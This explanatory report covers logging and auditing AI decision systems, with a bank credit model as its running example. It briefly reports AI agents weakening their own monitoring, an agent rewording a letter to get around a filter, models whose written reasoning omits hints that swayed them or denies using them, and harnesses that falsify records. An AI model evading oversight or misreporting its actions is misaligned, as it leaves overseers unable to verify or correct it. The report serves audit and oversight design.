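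Zhao argues that the auditor should then call the case undecidable and name the missing record. The auditor should not report a violation, because the officer may have had a good reason that the software never stored. Similarly, an empty field, such as a blank under "reviewer's action", could mean that nobody reviewed the case or that the software lost the review, so the system should write "no review required" when that is true.

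### Storing inputs, or pointers to them

The bank can copy each applicant's data into the log or store a pointer to the data in its customer system. A copy still shows what the model received if somebody later changes the customer record. However, it puts a second set of personal data where engineers and auditors may search, and the bank has to find both sets when it deletes any of the data.

A pointer avoids the duplicate, but the record it points to may change. If the applicant updates her income in July, a pointer to her customer record will lead the auditor to the new figure, so the pointer has to lead to a fixed copy from 14 May. The design by Ojewale and colleagues allows for this by putting hashes and redacted summaries in the general log, with references to fuller logs under stricter access controls. The bank could keep the inputs in a restricted store and put only the reference and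 the hash in the log. This seems the best choice for credit data, provided the bank gives both stores the same deletion date so that the log doesn't keep references to deleted inputs.

### Logging everything, or a sample

A random 5% sample would contain 2,000 of the bank's decisions a year, enough to estimate how often loan officers overrule the system. But it would have a 95% chance of missing the applicant's case. Sampling suits systems that make billions of minor decisions, such as spam filters, where hardly anyone will ask about a particular one.

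The bank should log every decision, including approvals, and have staff read a sample. An auditor needs the entries for people who got a loan to find out whether the bank treated the applicant worse than similar people.

### Reading a decision, or replaying it

An auditor can read the entry to see what the system recorded, and replay the decision to test whether that record is correct. To replay it, she loads the same model file, gives it the stored input and checks that it again returns a score of 604. A different score would mean that the input, the version or the score in the entry was wrong.

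She can also change one value at a time. If the same application with two years in the job scored 633, she would know that the applicant's short time in the job was enough to bring the score below the cut-off. The expert group had asked for this kind of evidence in its 2018 draft.

To replay a decision, the bank must keep the log, every model file, the programs that convert the input, the lending rules and a working copy of the old software. The replay must use the credit bureau's stored response, because a new query would return the applicant's current debts and might leave a trace on their credit file. The bank can test this setup by replaying a few old decisions after each model change.

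Auditors can answer many questions, such as whether an officer gave a reason, by reading the log alone. Replaying a decision cannot reproduce the officer's judgement, and it is less conclusive for language models, which may answer differently on a second run. If the host has withdrawn the model, the stored answer is the only evidence left.

### How long to keep the entries

Keeping logs for a long time helps people who complain late and auditors who look for slow changes. But EU data protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need for a stated purpose, and to delete it once they no longer need it for that purpose. The draft standard that VDE describes also limits long-term storage to logs that an organisation needs for legal or regulatory reasons.

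Nian and colleagues suggest recording selectively, redacting entries or keeping only hashes of deleted data, but acknowledge that they haven't shown which of these methods leave enough detail for an audit.

The bank can list the questions it expects to be asked and delete each field once it is no longer needed to answer any of them. It might keep the full entry for as long as a refused applicant can still take legal action, or longer if financial services law requires it. After that it could delete the inputs and the case identifier, and keep the month, versions, score, threshold and decisions for statistics. Nobody could then reconstruct the applicant's case, but an auditor could still see whether version 3 refused more people than version 2. The remaining entries are still personal data if the bank keeps a separate list that connects them to customers.

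### Loan officers in the log

A decision log also records the people who work with the system. The entry for 14 May shows that officer L-07 spent four minutes on the applicant's case. A year of entries would show how fast each officer works, when they take breaks and how often they disagree with the model.

Some of the data logged about officers is valuable evidence. If an officer accepted 200 recommendations in an hour, the human review was mostly a formality. An auditor may also need to know whether one officer treats certain applicants differently from the rest.

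The same data would let a manager rank the staff. Officers who know that every disagreement with the model will appear in their performance reviews have a reason to accept its recommendations, which would weaken the human check that the log is supposed to document.

The bank can reduce this risk by logging codes such as L-07 instead of officers' names and letting only its compliance department match codes to names, for investigations. It can give managers figures for whole teams and agree with staff representatives that nobody will use the log to assess individual performance. The draft logging standard includes user identifiers only where privacy permits. Leaving identifiers out would protect staff best, but then nobody could tell whether 50 doubtful refusals came from one officer or from ten.

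### Agents that take many steps

The credit model takes one step per case. An agent is a language model that chooses its own steps and uses tools such as databases and email. If the bank had an agent handle the whole application, it might read the payslips, query the credit bureau, look up the lending policy, recommend a decision and pass the case to a second agent that writes to the applicant. A log with only the application and the final letter would omit almost all the steps where an error could have occurred.

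The bank should add these records to the ordinary fields:

| Record | Invented example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call, with its arguments and result | Credit bureau query with name and date of birth; result €3,100 | Did the agent look up the right person? |
| Retrieved material | The passage on new jobs from the lending policy of 3 April | Did it rely on an outdated rule? |
| Failed and blocked attempts | A filter blocked the first letter; the agent changed it and tried again | Did it fix the problem or get around the filter? |
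| Approval | Officer L-07 approved this letter to this address | Did a person agree to this exact action? |
| Hand-over | First agent passed the case on with a two-line summary | Which agent introduced the error? |
| Settings | Model identifier, instructions, available tools | What was running at the time? |

The most important part of a log entry is the action's arguments, the specific values the agent supplied. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that shows a database query but not what the agent asked for or what came back. An auditor can tell that something happened but cannot reconstruct what. Some official drafts have the same gap. Zhao examined a September 2026 draft of an internet standard for agent identity and found that its minimum log fields include the requested action but not details such as the recipient of an email.

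Logs can also easily omit retries and approvals. In another of Nian and colleagues' examples, an agent reads customer records and sends an email. The log shows both actions but leaves out that a policy check had blocked an earlier email and that a person approved the rewritten one, so the auditor cannot tell whether the agent corrected its mistake or evaded the check.

An approval is weak evidence if the agent records it in its own log. Zhao compares two emails sent by an agent at a hypothetical company. A separate server recorded that a named user had approved the first email's recipient and attachment before the agent sent it. For the second, the agent's chat window recorded only that the user had clicked to confirm. Only the first was properly authorised under the company's policy. Even the server's record cannot show what the user understood. Asking for approval of every step may make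 users less attentive, because they get used to clicking, so Zhao would let one approval cover a defined batch of steps.

Hand-overs between agents are the least solved part of logging. When one agent delegates a task to another, which then calls an outside service, often only the last agent in the chain appears in the log. All the agents should record the same case identifier, and whoever runs the software that coordinates them can best enforce this. The log should also include what each agent read from shared memory. Nian and colleagues cite research in which an agent serving several people used one user's material when working for another, without any attacker involved. At the bank, one applicant's payslip could end up in another applicant's case.

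Detailed logging doesn't have to slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues tested a program that checks each tool call before it runs and records the arguments, the result and the policy decision. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, or about a quarter of a second over 30 steps, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds per answer. The program stopped all 48 prepared attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It was less reliable at identifying the chain of agents behind a call than at identifying the agent that made it. The researchers were testing their own program and haven't yet audited a working system from start to finish.

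Researchers have also tried hiding a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words, so that some information can be recovered when logs are missing. In most tests this method attributed 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent, but the figure fell to between 21% and 24% in a harder test that removed every agent's identifier. The method cannot check whether an agent followed the rules, so it does not replace a log.

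A bank buying an AI agent can use the "Auditability Card" in its tender. The card covers which actions and phases the system records, which rules an auditor can check, how far the auditor can trace responsibility, what protects the log entries, and what happens if logs are missing. Even with a full log, an auditor can only settle whether the system followed precise rules. She can check that a person approved each letter, but she must use judgement to decide whether a letter disclosed something that could identify another customer.

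### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text may leave out something that changed the answer, so a log that records it as the reason for the decision may be wrong.

Researchers usually test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. When the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

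In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 models with public parameters, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Depending on the model, the hint was acknowledged in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases. The exact figures are uncertain, because three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Still, the range is wide enough that a bank can't assume its own model is among the better ones.

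Young's study also suggests that a decision log should keep the model's reasoning text. A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of the answers that followed, so a log that stores only the final explanation would lose most of the acknowledgements. However, customers may not be able to log the full reasoning. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes how some providers return it to developers while others supply only a summary or an encrypted version.

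Similar problems occur without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites a study in which leading models could answer yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?", with an argument each time. The paper also reports cases in which the reasoning contained no false explanation, but nobody could have predicted the model's action from it. In *Project Ariadne* (2026), researchers forced an agent to start from the premise that humans are not changing the climate. The agent reached practically the same conclusion as before, so its reasoning had not determined the answer.

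A model's written reasoning is more informative when the task is hard. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), the reasoning tends to be faithful if the model needs it to solve the problem, but models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reviews evidence that the answer depends more on the written steps when the calculation is demanding. An agent's arithmetic on six payslips may therefore deserve more trust than its explanation of why an applicant seemed unreliable.

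An auditor can check from the log alone whether the reasoning fits the result. If the agent wrote that the applicant met every condition and then recommended a refusal, something went wrong. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) separates this check from the question of whether the text reflects the model's internal computation. An auditor cannot determine that from a transcript, and asking the model afterwards doesn't settle it either, since the same paper cites a 2026 study in which models denied having used a hint.

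The bank should keep the agent's reasoning where it can, but label it as text the model produced and not as the reason for the decision. The reasoning can give an auditor useful leads. If it mentions the applicant's address, she can replay the case several times with a different address and see whether the recommendation changes. She should run the same test even if the reasoning doesn't mention the address.

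### The cost of reading and protecting logs

At 4 KB per entry, 40,000 decisions a year produce 160 MB of logs. If an agent took 30 steps per case and each step needed 20 KB, the total would be 24 GB, which is 150 times as much but would still fit on a cheap memory stick.

Reading takes far more effort. At one minute per entry, reading the ordinary log would take 667 hours, or almost 17 weeks of full-time work. The agent log would contain 1.2 million steps, and reading them at ten seconds each would take more than 3,300 hours, or roughly two working years. Reading a 1% sample of the agent log, or 400 cases, would take 33 hours, which a bank can manage.

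Protecting the agent log is also expensive because it would gather payslips, debts and letters in one place, where a thief could take them all. The bank has to encrypt the log, limit who can search it, and review those permissions when people change jobs. Ojewale and colleagues suggest recording each export of log entries as another event, so that an auditor can see who received which evidence. Under the draft standard that VDE describes, outsiders may have access only if they can store the logs securely and delete them when no longer needed. The bank should put these conditions in its contract with the auditor.

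### Common failures

Many logs fail because nobody reads them. The bank's log would have shown that version 3 was still running after its waiver had expired. A nightly program that checked the date and version in each entry against the waiver would have raised the alarm after the first day, about 1,600 applications sooner. Simple programs can also count empty fields, flag versions the bank never approved and report sudden changes in how often officers overrule the model. Somebody has to be responsible for responding to the alarms.

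When a log lacks model version numbers, it is often because the team had only one model when it built the log and saw no need for a version field. The scoring server should automatically write the hash of the loaded model file into each entry, and stop scoring if it can't. For an agent, the version must also cover the instructions and settings.

The third common failure is an override without a reason. If officer L-07 had lent to the applicant despite the recommendation, an entry with only "override: yes" would not show whether the officer had found an error in her income, known about a guarantor or done a friend a favour. The software company could not learn from the case either. A menu of standard reasons makes overrides easier to count, but busy staff will choose "other" if the menu allows it, so the software should require a sentence of explanation for every override. It should lock that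 sentence when the officer closes the case and add any later explanation as a new, dated line, because a reason written in May is much better evidence than one written in November, after the complaint arrived.

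## Checking that the logs are complete and unaltered

The auditor now has the log entry for 14 May, which shows a score of 604 and a refusal. She doesn't know whether somebody edited it after the complaint, or whether the bank made other decisions that were never logged. She needs to check the log's integrity, meaning that its entries are still as the system wrote them, and its completeness, meaning that it contains every event it should.

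A log can have integrity without being complete. Suppose the bank's scoring server lost its connection to the log for three days in May and about 330 decisions went unrecorded, but nobody altered the existing entries. A complete log can also lack integrity, for example if somebody changed the applicant's income in the log in November.

Investigating the complaint requires logs that are both complete and unaltered, because the auditor compares the applicant's entry with those of similar people. If the bank approved 50 people who scored below 620 and those entries are missing, the refusal will look like ordinary practice when it wasn't.

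Financial auditors have long treated whether the recorded transactions took place and whether the accounts include every transaction they should as separate questions. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, a standard on audit evidence from the US body that oversees the auditors of listed companies, calls these occurrence and completeness. An auditor who relies on information a company produced must test its accuracy and completeness, or test the company's controls over them.

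The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) already requires EU banks to protect logs against tampering and deletion, to detect when a logging system fails, and to synchronise their computers' clocks, which helps an auditor match entries from two systems. Its purpose is IT security. It lists events to log, such as system changes and network traffic, but does not mention decisions about customers, and it lets each bank choose how to protect its logs.

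### Building a hash chain

In a hash chain, each entry's hash is computed from the entry and the previous hash. A real log would use a formula such as SHA-256. The simplified formula here multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the applicant's score, and keeps the last two digits. For the first entry, the previous hash is set to 0.

| Entry | Score | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 604 | 7 × 0 + 604 = 604 | 04 |
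| 2 | 655 | 7 × 4 + 655 = 683 | 83 |
| 3 | 590 | 7 × 83 + 590 = 1,171 | 71 |

Suppose somebody changes the first score to 584, so that the applicant no longer seems to have come close to the cut-off. The hash of entry 1 should then be 84, but the log shows 04. If the person corrects that hash too, the hash of entry 2 should be 43 instead of 83. Deleting an entry from the middle also causes a mismatch. Without entry 2, the hash of entry 3 should be 18 instead of 71. The auditor finds such mismatches by recalculating the chain from the beginning.

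A two-digit hash is too short for real use, since one false entry in a hundred would match by chance. With SHA-256 this practically never happens. The hash should also cover the whole entry, including the time, the input, the versions and the loan officer's reason. As with the loan records, the bank should first hash each entry's contents together with a random value and then chain those hashes. It can then delete an applicant's data on schedule without breaking the chain.

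### Why somebody outside needs a checkpoint

A bank that holds the whole chain can change an entry and recalculate every hash after it. In the toy example, it would store 84, 43 and 91, and the auditor would find a consistent chain. Recalculating the hashes for 40,000 entries takes an ordinary computer less than a second. A digital signature on the log doesn't help much if the bank holds the signing key, because it can sign the new chain too.

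The remedy is a checkpoint, a copy of the latest hash that somebody outside the bank keeps. If the auditor received "entry 3, hash 71" in May, she will notice in November that the hash of entry 3 is now 91. She would also notice if the bank had deleted entry 3 from the end of the log, which the chain alone would not reveal because entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain.

A checkpoint is a few dozen characters long and reveals nothing useful about customers. The bank could send one every evening to its auditor, its supervisor or a public timestamping service. The recipient only has to store it with the date.

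A checkpoint protects only the entries that existed when the bank sent it. The bank makes about 110 decisions a day, so somebody could alter about that many unnoticed before a nightly checkpoint, or up to 10,000 before a quarterly one. A checkpoint from any day between the applicant's refusal and her complaint would rule out the most worrying possibility, that the bank rewrote her entry because she complained.

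### Merkle trees

To check one entry against a checkpoint, the auditor needs the hashes of all the entries in the chain. With a Merkle tree, the auditor needs far fewer. The tree combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until only one is left. This last hash, called the root, serves as the checkpoint.

Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, describe the version that Certificate Transparency uses. This is a system of public logs for the certificates that identify secure websites. Their example has seven entries, and each letter in the diagram is a hash:

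```
              root
            /      \
          k          l
        /   \      /   \
       g     h    i     j
      / \   / \  / \    |
      a b   c d  e f    |
      1 2   3 4  5 6    7
```

To prove that entry 4 is in the log, the operator (whoever runs the log) gives the auditor the entry and the hashes c, g and l. She hashes the entry to get d, combines c and d to get h, combines g and h to get k, and combines k and l to get the root. If the result matches her checkpoint, the entry is in the log, and she has confirmed this without seeing anybody else's data. The formula hashes single entries slightly differently from pairs of hashes, so nobody can pass off a hash from the middle of the tree as an entry.

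Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. A tree with 15 levels has room for 32,768 entries and one with 16 has room for 65,536, so 16 hashes are enough to prove that an entry is in the bank's log of 40,000. With SHA-256, the bank could send the applicant's lawyer these hashes in 512 bytes.

A similar proof shows that a log has only grown since an earlier checkpoint. With at most 17 hashes, the bank can show that its log of 40,000 entries still begins with exactly the entries it contained in May.

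Certificate Transparency also offers some protection against missing entries. When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed receipt, and anyone with the receipt can later demand proof that the certificate is in the log. If the operator can't supply that proof, the log has failed. Laurie and colleagues intend for browsers to eventually reject certificates that aren't in a log, which would give the companies that issue certificates a strong reason to log them all.

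The bank could do something similar by printing a receipt on every decision letter and blocking any letter without one. A fault in the logging would then stop the letters, and somebody would notice within a day.

A dishonest operator could show different versions of a log to different people. Laurie and colleagues don't solve this problem, and say that users therefore have to trust each log. If the bank sends its checkpoints to both the auditor and the supervisor, the two can compare them. Two different roots for the same evening would mean that the bank keeps two logs.

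### Who could have altered the evidence

Nian and colleagues grade a log by its protection, from none through append-only and hash-chained to signed. Only two of the approaches they surveyed had any cryptographic protection at all. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, instead ask who could have altered the evidence without detection:

| Grade | Evidence | Who could still falsify it unnoticed |
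|---|---|---|
| 0 | An AI agent's own account of what it did | The agent, its operator or its provider |
| 1 | Logs that the operator or provider controls | The operator or provider |
| 2 | Signed records, with checkpoints held outside | A provider that writes a false record before the checkpoint |
| 3 | Records from secure hardware that proves which program wrote them | Somebody who breaks the hardware's protection |

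Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale is more useful to an auditor. A log that the bank signs with its own key reaches the top of Nian and colleagues' scale, even though the bank could still rewrite the log and sign it again. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, the same log stays at grade 1 until an outsider holds a checkpoint.

They give an audit's evidence the lowest grade of any record its conclusion depends on. If the finding about the applicant rests partly on an approval in a spreadsheet that anyone at the bank can edit, excellent protection of the decision log doesn't raise the grade. They suggest grade 2 as a minimum for high-risk systems, but call this provisional because it comes from a model rather than measurements.

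The grade also doesn't show how much a record covers. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a register of web pages in which 74 readings had stopped at exactly the program's limit of 8,388,608 bytes. The hash of such a reading is correct, and secure hardware could attest to it, but the reading is evidence of only the first part of the page. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to include a note on whether the reading finished, what it was meant to cover, and what it left out and why. If the bank's log came with the note "Website applications only; branch staff decide the others on paper", the auditor would know to check the paper decisions too.

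### Events that nobody recorded

A hash chain cannot reveal that a decision was never logged, because its hashes and checkpoints are computed only from the entries that exist and will all still match. A Merkle tree has the same limit. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident logs of AI agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals and guarantees only that nobody can alter, delete or reorder recorded events unnoticed.

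Events can go missing from a log without dishonesty. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) measured a log that lost 9.66% of its records when two programs wrote to it at the same time and 31.32% when eight did. A change to the software stopped the losses. In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which its agents had weakened their own monitoring during routine tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

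Numbering events makes some omissions visible. *HANSARD* (2026) describes a design for systems of several agents in which separate programs watch each channel the agents use and number everything that passes through, so a lost record leaves a gap in the numbers. The method does not cover channels that no program watches.

A bank's website could give each application a case number on arrival, before scoring begins. If the log jumped from 014711 to 014713, the auditor would ask what had happened to application 014712. The program that assigns the numbers must be separate from the one that writes the log, because a single program that failed to record a decision might also fail to assign it a number, leaving no gap.

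### Wording a claim so that an auditor can check it

Zhao (October 2026) applies the distinction between integrity and completeness to promises that companies make about their AI agents, such as "a person approves every external email". An auditor can't check this promise as it stands, because it doesn't specify a period or what counts as approval. For Zhao, a claim is auditable if somebody specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

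1. the policy, and which version of it
2. the actions and the period that the claim covers
3. the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
4. the rule for reaching a verdict.

The paper's example is the hypothetical firm whose agent sent one properly authorised email and one that the user had confirmed only in a chat window. The reworded claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March complied with version 3 of policy P-7, which requires a person to approve the recipient and the attachment beforehand. This claim is narrower than the original promise because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets one approval cover several documents. The relevant records are the agent's own log, an authorisation server's list of approvals, and a mail gateway's list of deliveries.

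There are three possible verdicts:

- **Contradicted:** reliable records show that at least one action broke the policy. If the violation is a missing approval, the list of approvals must be complete for the relevant period.
- **Supported:** the evidence covers every action in the claim, and each one complied.
- **Undecidable:** neither of these holds, and the auditor names the missing record.

Zhao then takes the claim through five states of the evidence:

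| State | What the auditor has | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's settings, which include an approval step | Claim undecidable, because settings don't show what the agent sent |
| B | For the authorised email, all three records agree on the recipient and attachment | This email complied; the others still need checking |
| C | For the email confirmed only in the chat window, the complete list of approvals has no entry | Claim contradicted |
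| D | For a third, the agent's log names no approval, and the firm lost that hour of the approvals list while moving its data | Undecidable for this email; the loss is a separate finding |
| E | The agent's signed and chained log passes every check and lists three emails, but the gateway lists four from the agent's account | Undecidable for the fourth email |

State E shows why verifying a log isn't enough. Everything in the agent's log is correct, but the auditor would not have known about a fourth email without the gateway. The verdict is still "undecidable" rather than "contradicted", because other people can use the same account and the gateway didn't record who sent the email.

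### Why a company's own log cannot prove full compliance

Zhao's central argument is a short proof based on two possible versions of March. In one, the agent sent two emails, both with approval. In the other, it sent the same two emails and a third without approval, which the firm left out of its log. The log is identical in both versions, so an auditor who reads only the log must give the same verdict in both, and "supported" would be wrong in the second. To avoid ever giving a wrong verdict, she must answer "undecidable".

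Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints don't help detect an email that was never logged, because its absence doesn't affect the entries they protect. The same problem arises when the firm's own records are the only evidence that a person approved each email. It is much easier to disprove the claim that every email was approved, because one email missing from a complete list of approvals is enough.

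The proof depends on several assumptions. The audited company may leave actions out of its records but never invents any. Independent writers, such as the gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the company can't alter their records. An approval from a signed-in account comes from the account's owner.

It is generous to assume that companies never invent actions, but dropping that assumption would only give the auditor more reasons to doubt the company's log. I find it harder to accept the assumption that the writers are independent, because in the example other teams at the same firm run the gateway and the authorisation server. This separation protects against a faulty agent or a careless team, but an auditor who distrusts the management would want a record from outside the firm.

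The proof also sets a strict standard by requiring a verdict that can never be wrong. Financial auditors usually work with samples and accept a small risk of error, but Zhao does not consider sampling. A sample can reveal that events are missing from a log only if the auditor draws it from a source other than that log.

The email case is an invented example, and nobody has tested the method. But the paper outlines a test in which researchers would plant known violations, remove some of the records, and count how often auditors reached the right verdict.

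If the software company advertises "complete and tamper-proof logs", the bank should ask before buying who outside the company holds a checkpoint, and which record of the same events comes from another source. Good answers would show that the log is tamper-evident and give some evidence that it is complete, although nobody can show that a log is tamper-proof.

### What happened when researchers falsified records

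Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested whether an outside log helps expose falsified records. The program that runs an AI agent and carries out its actions, called a harness, usually writes the only record of them. They made one harness falsify its record in 28 runs by leaving out something the model had written or adding something it hadn't. The harness's own hash chain flagged none of the falsifications, while a log kept outside the harness exposed all 28.

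The hash chain was bound to fail because the harness calculated it over a record that was already false. The outside log's success was less predictable, because a method that compares two logs could also raise many false alarms. The researchers therefore tested it on new records. In a set for which they had fixed every rule in advance, the method found 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of 84 unaltered records.

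In an earlier set, the method detected 109 of 115 alterations, but its false alarms are harder to judge. It flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records using the exceptions the researchers had named beforehand, and only one after they added more exceptions.

They also found gaps that nobody had planted. The researchers ran SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, exactly as released, and in 19 of 28 runs its record looked complete but left out some of the model's actions. Using the outside log, they found that 33 of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses would have misled a reader.

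Without a second log to compare against, careful readers missed more than half of the altered records. One AI model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the unaltered ones. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the unaltered ones. None of the 16 harnesses and similar frameworks the researchers examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it.

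The tests covered five harnesses and fourteen programming tasks of at most seven minutes each, so they don't show how well the method would work for an agent that handles loans for months. An outside log also covers only the points being monitored, and whoever runs it could falsify it. In one set of runs, Dai and colleagues could check their outside log against the model provider's copies, and all 708 exchanges matched. Storage should not be an obstacle, because the outside log needed to be only about 8% larger than the records it was used to check.

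### Testing the bank's log

The bank doesn't need new technology for a first test, because it already has a second record of its decisions. It sends every applicant a letter, and a different department runs the system that produces the letters. Using the four parts from Zhao, the auditor could write the bank's claim like this (the details are invented):

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy | Logging policy, version 2: every decision letter has a log entry with the same case number and decision |
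| Actions and period | All 40,000 decision letters from the twelve months to 30 November |
| Records and writers | List of letters, from the customer service department; decision log, from the lending department |
| Rule | One confirmed letter without a matching entry contradicts the claim; a match for every letter supports it; otherwise it is undecidable |

She then works through these steps:

1. She gets the list of letters directly from customer service, so that the lending department can't filter it first.
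2. She draws 299 letters using her own random numbers.
3. She looks up each case number in the decision log and compares the decision and date.
4. Where she finds no entry, she looks for an innocent explanation. The letter may have been a duplicate, or may have concerned an existing loan.
5. She draws a second sample from the log and looks for the letters, to find entries for decisions that the bank never sent or never made.

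If she drew only from the log, she would never find a missing entry, because every decision in her sample would have one.

The auditor checks 299 letters because, if 1% of the entries are missing, that gives her a 95% chance of finding at least one missing entry. Each randomly chosen letter has a 99% chance of having its entry, so the chance that all 299 have one is 0.99 to the power of 299, or just under 5%. Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* gives the same figure for product testing, where 299 items without a failure give 95% confidence that at least 99% are sound. The standards organisation ASTM (2023) uses a slightly different formula for finite lists like the bank's, which would reduce her sample by only a couple of letters.

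The sample is much weaker against smaller gaps:

| Share of entries missing | Number in a year | Chance that 299 letters reveal at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,000 | Practically certain |
| 1% | 400 | 95% |
| 0.5% | 200 | 78% |
| 0.1% | 40 | 26% |
| A single entry | 1 | 0.7% |

A clean sample therefore lets the auditor report, with 95% confidence, that less than 1% of the entries are missing. That could still be a few hundred people, so she can't claim that every decision is in the log. If three letters had no entry, her best estimate would be 1%, or 400 a year, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 80 to 1,200. She should look at what the three have in common. If the bank sent them all on the same afternoon, a server probably failed. If one loan officer handled all three, that officer may have kept the decisions out of the log or deleted the entries.

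When both systems use the same case numbers, the auditor can skip sampling for the basic check, because a computer can match two lists of 40,000 numbers in seconds. PCAOB's examples of when an auditor might test every item include a procedure that software can apply to all of them. She would still need a sample for checks that require a person to read the records, such as whether the reason in the letter agrees with the loan officer's reason in the log. At two minutes per letter, 299 letters take about ten hours.

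As a second record, the letters don't cover applications that people abandoned after the model had scored them. The bank also controls both systems, so the test will catch accidental errors and tampering by a lone employee more reliably than a deliberate effort by management.

The credit bureau could provide better evidence, because it is a separate company and normally keeps its own record of each enquiry the bank makes. Under the PCAOB's general rules, evidence is more reliable if it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company being audited, and if the auditor obtains it directly. The auditor should therefore ask the bureau for the list of enquiries herself, with the bank's permission, and exclude any unrelated to a loan application.

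A second record also creates a second store of personal data. Zhao recommends keeping only the fields needed for the verdict. For the bank's test, these are the case number, the date and the decision.

The bank can run the full match every night without waiting for an auditor. It should watch the results most closely after each of its three model changes a year, when new software is most likely to break the logging. If staff find a gap the next morning, they may still be able to fill it from the scoring server's temporary files, which will probably be gone by November. They would need to mark the new entries as late.

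## Recording outcomes and effects on people

An auditor can use a complete and unaltered decision log to confirm that a bank refused a loan applicant on 14 May. She can't use it to find out whether the applicant would have repaid the loan, how the refusal affected the applicant, or whether the bank refuses similar people unusually often. The High-Level Expert Group on AI wanted such outcomes and effects logged too. The decision log ends when the loan officer closes the case, so the bank also needs an outcome record that it can keep adding to for years.

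### Linking a decision to later events

The record of every later event needs the case identifier from the decision log, here 014712. The bank can easily lose this link because its loan department numbers only loans, which a refused applicant doesn't have, and its complaints department may file her letter under her name.

| Event | What to record | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment | Date and size of each missed payment, final result | Bank; the credit bureau has loans from other lenders |
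| Complaint | Date, subject, the applicant's own words | Bank, and an ombudsman if she goes further |
| Appeal | Who decided, on what evidence, with what result | Bank, ombudsman or court |
| Reversal | Old and new decision, and what had gone wrong | Bank |
| Correction | Wrong and right value, and who else had received the wrong one | Bank or credit bureau; software company if its program caused the error |
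| Reported harm | What happened, when, and who reported it | Bank; often only a debt adviser or the applicant herself |

Recording the cause of a reversal is as important as recording the reversal. If the applicant mistyped her income, the bank has to correct only one case. But if the software divided monthly incomes by twelve, hundreds of other refusals may be wrong, and nobody will look for them if the record contains only the word "reversed".

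The bank keeps most of these records, but the software company is the one that can repair the model. The AI Act does not specifically require the bank to report successful appeals to the company, so their contract should require it. A monthly file with the case identifier, model version, decision and outcome would be enough, without names.

Repayment data arrive slowly because the software company's definition of default covers two years of payments. By the time the company has full results for version 3, the bank will have changed the model about six more times. The bank also has to join the repayment data to its log before it deletes the case identifiers from the log.

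Complaints arrive sooner but are a poor measure of error, because most people who suffer a mistake may never complain. Suppose the bank refuses 4,240 people in a quarter, 40 of them complain and it reverses 20 refusals. That is half of the complaints and 0.5% of the refusals, but neither figure is the error rate. The bank could get a better estimate by having a second officer re-examine 200 randomly chosen refusals without seeing the first officer's reasons. If ten were wrong, the bank could estimate that it had wrongly refused about 210 people that quarter.

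### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

For years, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, stopped their childcare allowance and demanded earlier payments back. A computer model helped select applications that looked suspicious. The model used a few dozen indicators, including second nationality, and learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications, according to IAPP's *Greetings from The Netherlands*. The Dutch data protection authority later found that the tax authority had used dual nationality in a discriminatory way (AP, 2020).

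An auditor could have found the nationality indicator in good documentation of the model, but not the financial ruin, which resulted from what officials did next. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, describes an "all or nothing" approach to errors, under which parents had to repay in full. Officials also denied payment plans to parents whom they accused of malice or gross negligence.

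Judges learned of these outcomes late. The Council of State, which ruled on parents' appeals, did not change its approach until October 2019. In NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023), the head of the Council's judicial division, Bart Jan van Ettekoven, says the tax authority had always reported that it would make a payment arrangement. It later turned out that the authority had not followed the guidelines on what people could afford. A record of what each family paid, and what debts followed, would have contradicted the authority's assurances.

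Better records might not have been enough. Officials at another ministry warned in August 2013 that full repayment was a harsh penalty for uninformed parents, and the National Ombudsman described the problems of several hundred families in 2017. The government treated those families as an isolated case, which the inquiry attributed partly to fear of the costs and of bad publicity. Still, the lack of figures on all the families made the warnings easier to dismiss.

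Some of the harm can no longer be counted. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit scandal* (2022) reports that many affected parents also had children taken into care, but the Netherlands started registering such removals only in 2015, more than a decade after the affair began. Statistics Netherlands later matched the list of victims with child protection records, but could not determine whether the affair had caused the removals because it had no access to the case files, according to NL Times' *Far more children taken from homes of victims* (2022).

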